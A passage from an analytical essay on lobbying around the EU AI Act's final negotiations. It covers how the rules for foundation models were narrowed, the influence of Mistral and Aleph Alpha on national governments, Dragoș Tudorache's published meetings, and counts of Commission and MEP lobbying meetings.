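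The method would need changes before anyone could use it on Tudorache and general-purpose AI. It leaves out individual companies because associations mostly represent them and they rarely publish position papers, so Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would be missing. The company papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government can't fill that gap because they date from the trilogues, after Parliament had voted. The method also leaves out amendments that add a new article, because the language model tended to invent their meaning when it had no earlier wording to compare. This would exclude Article 28b.

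*Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's dissertation, studies five of the largest companies, Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, partly through confidential interviews with policymakers. It is about the Council, so it does not examine how Parliament reached its position or whom Tudorache met. It also "assumes the existence and influence of lobbying" from the start, but influence is the part of the Observatory's argument that most needs testing.

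## Final negotiations and the European start-ups, June 2023 to July 2024

The trilogues began in June 2023, straight after Parliament's vote, and Tudorache and Benifei had to defend Parliament's text against the member states' governments. Shortly before the meeting of 24 October, Tudorache told Euronews (2023) that the main remaining disputes were over foundation models, the governance of the Act, and the exemptions from its bans that the Council wanted for law enforcement. The large technology companies concentrated their lobbying on foundation models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

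### How the rules for foundation models shrank

Parliament went into the talks with Article 28b, which put duties on every developer of a foundation model. Google and Microsoft sent the member states their own proposals, which Corporate Europe Observatory later obtained from the Swedish government. In early September, Google asked for rules that would cover only the most capable models, and only for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a developer had not put on the market. Both companies opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material.

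Meta sent a 134-page document laid out in four columns like the one the negotiators were using. Three columns gave the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council. The fourth, where the negotiators would have written their draft agreement, held "Meta's suggestion". The US government also sent suggested edits in August, including one that the experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

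By October the Council was reportedly considering a tiered system, with outside audits for "very capable foundation models". The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, estimated that about ten providers would fall into that top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The press reported the plan on 17 October, but Microsoft had already argued in a paper dated 13 October that the Act should focus only on the most capable category of models. The Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That is plausible, but the paper's wording doesn't prove it, since Google had asked for a similar limit more than a month earlier.

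France, Germany and Italy then reportedly opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over it. The French government considered the obligations Parliament proposed too strict for a country trying to build its own AI industry. The German government argued for regulating the uses of AI rather than the models, much as Google and Microsoft had in 2022.

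Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes the deal as a victory for the developers because it dropped most of Parliament's binding obligations, kept only transparency rules for general-purpose AI as a whole, and applied stricter duties only to systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The Observatory wrote that GPT-4 was then the only system above the threshold.

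The final Act sets the threshold at 10^25 computing operations. Developers of models above it must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training material. The Act imposes these duties even though Google and Microsoft had asked the negotiators to drop copyright disclosure and the three governments had opposed any rules for general-purpose models. Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to deal with foreseeable risks to health, rights and democracy, but the comparable duties in the final Act cover only the largest models.

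The earlier figure of about ten providers and the later figure of one system measure different things. The Future Society counted companies that might fit a draft description, while the Observatory counted existing systems above a fixed threshold of computing power. Such a threshold also covers more models as developers use more computing power.

The negotiators loosened the high-risk category further. The Commission proposed three conditions under which a company could decide for itself that its system was not high-risk. Parliament's legal service objected that this left "wide room to producers", and more than a hundred civil society organisations called it a dangerous loophole. The negotiators still agreed on the idea in principle in late October. Parliament was partly responsible for this change, since it had proposed its own opt-out in June.

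Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. A corrigendum dated 19 April, reproduced in *ToC of AI Act Final version* (2024), slightly changed its wording.

### Tudorache's entries from June 2023

Tudorache has no confirmed meeting with Mistral AI or Aleph Alpha, the French and German start-ups that lobbied hardest against the rules for foundation models. The Observatory's research on the two companies does not mention him or describe any meeting between them and an MEP. He may still have met them, since as a rapporteur he was an obvious person for both to approach.

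The Observatory's studies don't list his entries between 15 June 2023 and July 2024 or give his total for 2021 to 2024. Its last count of MEPs' meetings used data from 12 October 2023, so it misses the two months before the December deal and may also miss some of his earlier meetings during the trilogues. Parliament's guidance tied publication deadlines to committee and plenary votes, and the next plenary vote on the Act after June 2023 was in March 2024. On that reading, he could have met a company in July 2023 and properly left the meeting unpublished until well after the deal.

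Anyone with access to the entries could make the missing tally. The Integrity Watch Data Hub, which Suresh and colleagues used for their study, covers meetings from the whole 2019–2024 term and identifies each MEP by Parliament's ID number. A single query of Parliament's search tool would probably also be enough for one member, since users can download up to 1,000 entries per query, according to *Methodology & caveats*, a page on MP of the Week, a small independent site about MEPs.

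Sorting the organisations by type would take more work, since someone would have to classify the unregistered ones by hand. A sensible search for Mistral would include "Mistral", "Mistral AI" and the names of its founders and advisers.

### How Mistral and Aleph Alpha reached governments

The case against the two start-ups comes from research that Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German group LobbyControl and the French group Observatoire des Multinationales. The three groups announced it on 12 March 2024, the day before Parliament's final vote, and warned that companies could go on to weaken the Act while the authorities implemented it (Corporate Europe Observatory).

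Mistral was founded in the spring of 2023 and had 22 employees. Just over two months later, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital policy department, to discuss generative AI. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron at the Elysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had been able to say something one week and see the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next.

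Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, Macron's former secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, O said that "we need more regulation" of AI, even if Europe had different rules from the United States. A year later he helped start an open letter from 150 European companies claiming that the Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and that French senators had criticised his conflict of interest. O also sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Google and Meta.

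Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including meetings with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister, Robert Habeck, and the digital minister, Volker Wissing. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models. This became the German position. In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI, and Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that would include general-purpose AI.

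An MEP's record would not contain any of these contacts, because Viola worked for the Commission, and Macron and the German ministers belonged to national governments. Even if Tudorache had published every meeting within a day, his entries would not have covered the lobbying that the three groups consider decisive. The governments then took their positions into the Council, and his talks with the Council were negotiations, not lobby meetings.

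Some of the pressure could also have reached Tudorache through his own group, Renew, which included Macron's party. There is no evidence that it did, but he would not have had to publish a conversation with a French colleague about Mistral's concerns.

The three groups have stronger evidence of access than of its effect. The German government adopted a position that Aleph Alpha had argued for, and Polu's comment links a specific conversation to a specific announcement, although he had an obvious reason to exaggerate his own importance. Both companies were content with the result. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis praised "significant improvements on the finish line".

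But the French and German governments had their own reasons. France wanted a European competitor to ChatGPT. In an internal memo in April 2023, before the 12 meetings began, the German economy ministry had recommended making itself visible in AI. Microsoft had also been making the argument about applications and models for more than a year, so the German government could have heard it elsewhere. The start-ups probably made an existing policy easier to defend, because a minister could present it as help for a European company, but it is less likely that they created the policy.

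### Lobbying of the Commission

MEPs published fewer meetings on AI after the June vote, while the Commission's published meetings peaked in June and July. The Commission was helping to broker the compromise, so lobbyists had good reason to turn to it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in one day.

In its November 2023 report, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials that year. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations (ten of them with Google), 12 with civil society, and one with academics or research institutes. The ratio of business to civil society meetings was seven to one, slightly higher than among MEPs.

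The Observatory gives two figures for business's share of meetings in 2023. It first reported 86%, which is 84 out of 97 (86.6%) rounded down. In March 2024, it gave the share of meetings with "corporate interests" as 78%, without stating the number of meetings.

Later data could explain the difference. The first count came out in November, before the end of the year, and the Commission may have added older meetings after that. About 30 additional meetings would have brought business's share down to 78% if half of them were with business, and 11 would have been enough if none were.

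The Observatory may also have classified some lobbyists differently the second time. Moving eight of the original 84 meetings out of the business category would produce 78% without any new data. Without the total behind the second figure, we can't tell which explanation is right, so the drop from 86% to 78% doesn't show that the Commission began meeting more with civil society. On either figure, more than three-quarters of the meetings were with business.

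### Microsoft's partnership with Mistral

In February 2024, two months after the deal on the Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. This was awkward for anyone who had defended lighter rules as a way to make Europe less dependent on American technology.

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Microsoft and Mistral had been planning the partnership during the negotiations. According to Bertuzzi, many people involved in the Act had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end, as Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green MEPs asked Commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest. The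 Commission also announced it would look into the partnership under competition law. The Observatory's March 2024 account includes no reply to the Greens from the Commission or either company, and no comment from Tudorache.

The timing justified asking whether Mistral was acting for Microsoft, but it is weak evidence that it was. Mistral built models, so it had its own reasons to oppose rules on them. The investment was also small compared with the €105 million that Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding. Microsoft and Google may have lobbied less because three governments were already making their case. Showing that Mistral was a front would require evidence that Microsoft had some say in its lobbying, such as messages about it or an early draft of the partnership.

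Meeting records could not settle this either. If Mistral had met Tudorache on Microsoft's behalf, his entry would have listed only Mistral, because the form requires the visitor's name but not the names of others who stood to benefit.

### The Washington visit

Tudorache visited Washington in September 2023, in the middle of the trilogues. He told Axios that on earlier trips he had mostly tried to explain the EU's approach. This time he found American lawmakers motivated to act on AI themselves.

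The old disclosure rule did not cover his talks with officials there, but he would have had to publish a scheduled meeting about the Act with an American company on the same trip.

Tudorache visited Washington days after Parliament had voted to widen the duty to publish meetings. Had he gone in November, he would probably have had to publish his meetings with officials too. The exemption for such meetings mattered for the AI Act because the US government had sent its suggested edits the month before. Tudorache may not have discussed them in Washington, but under the old rule a foreign government could lobby a rapporteur on the Act's wording, and the rapporteur did not have to publish the meeting.

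### Counts under the wider rule

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory used the same kind of count to study large technology companies' meetings with far-right MEPs. The wider rule makes such a study easier because it covers every MEP. But far-right members are among the least likely to publish their meetings, so any count probably understates how often they meet lobbyists.

The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* gives a broader count from the same period, in which technology companies had 699 meetings with 243 MEPs, about a third of Parliament. The five largest US firms had more meetings with MEPs than the US Mission to the EU and the American Chamber of Commerce combined. Leading US technology firms averaged 37.1 meetings a month at the end of Joe Biden's presidency and 44.5 in Donald Trump's second term, a rise of 20%. Some of that increase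 may be unrelated to Trump, because the Biden months include a summer recess and the weeks after the new Parliament first sat in July 2024, when members were still dividing up their work.
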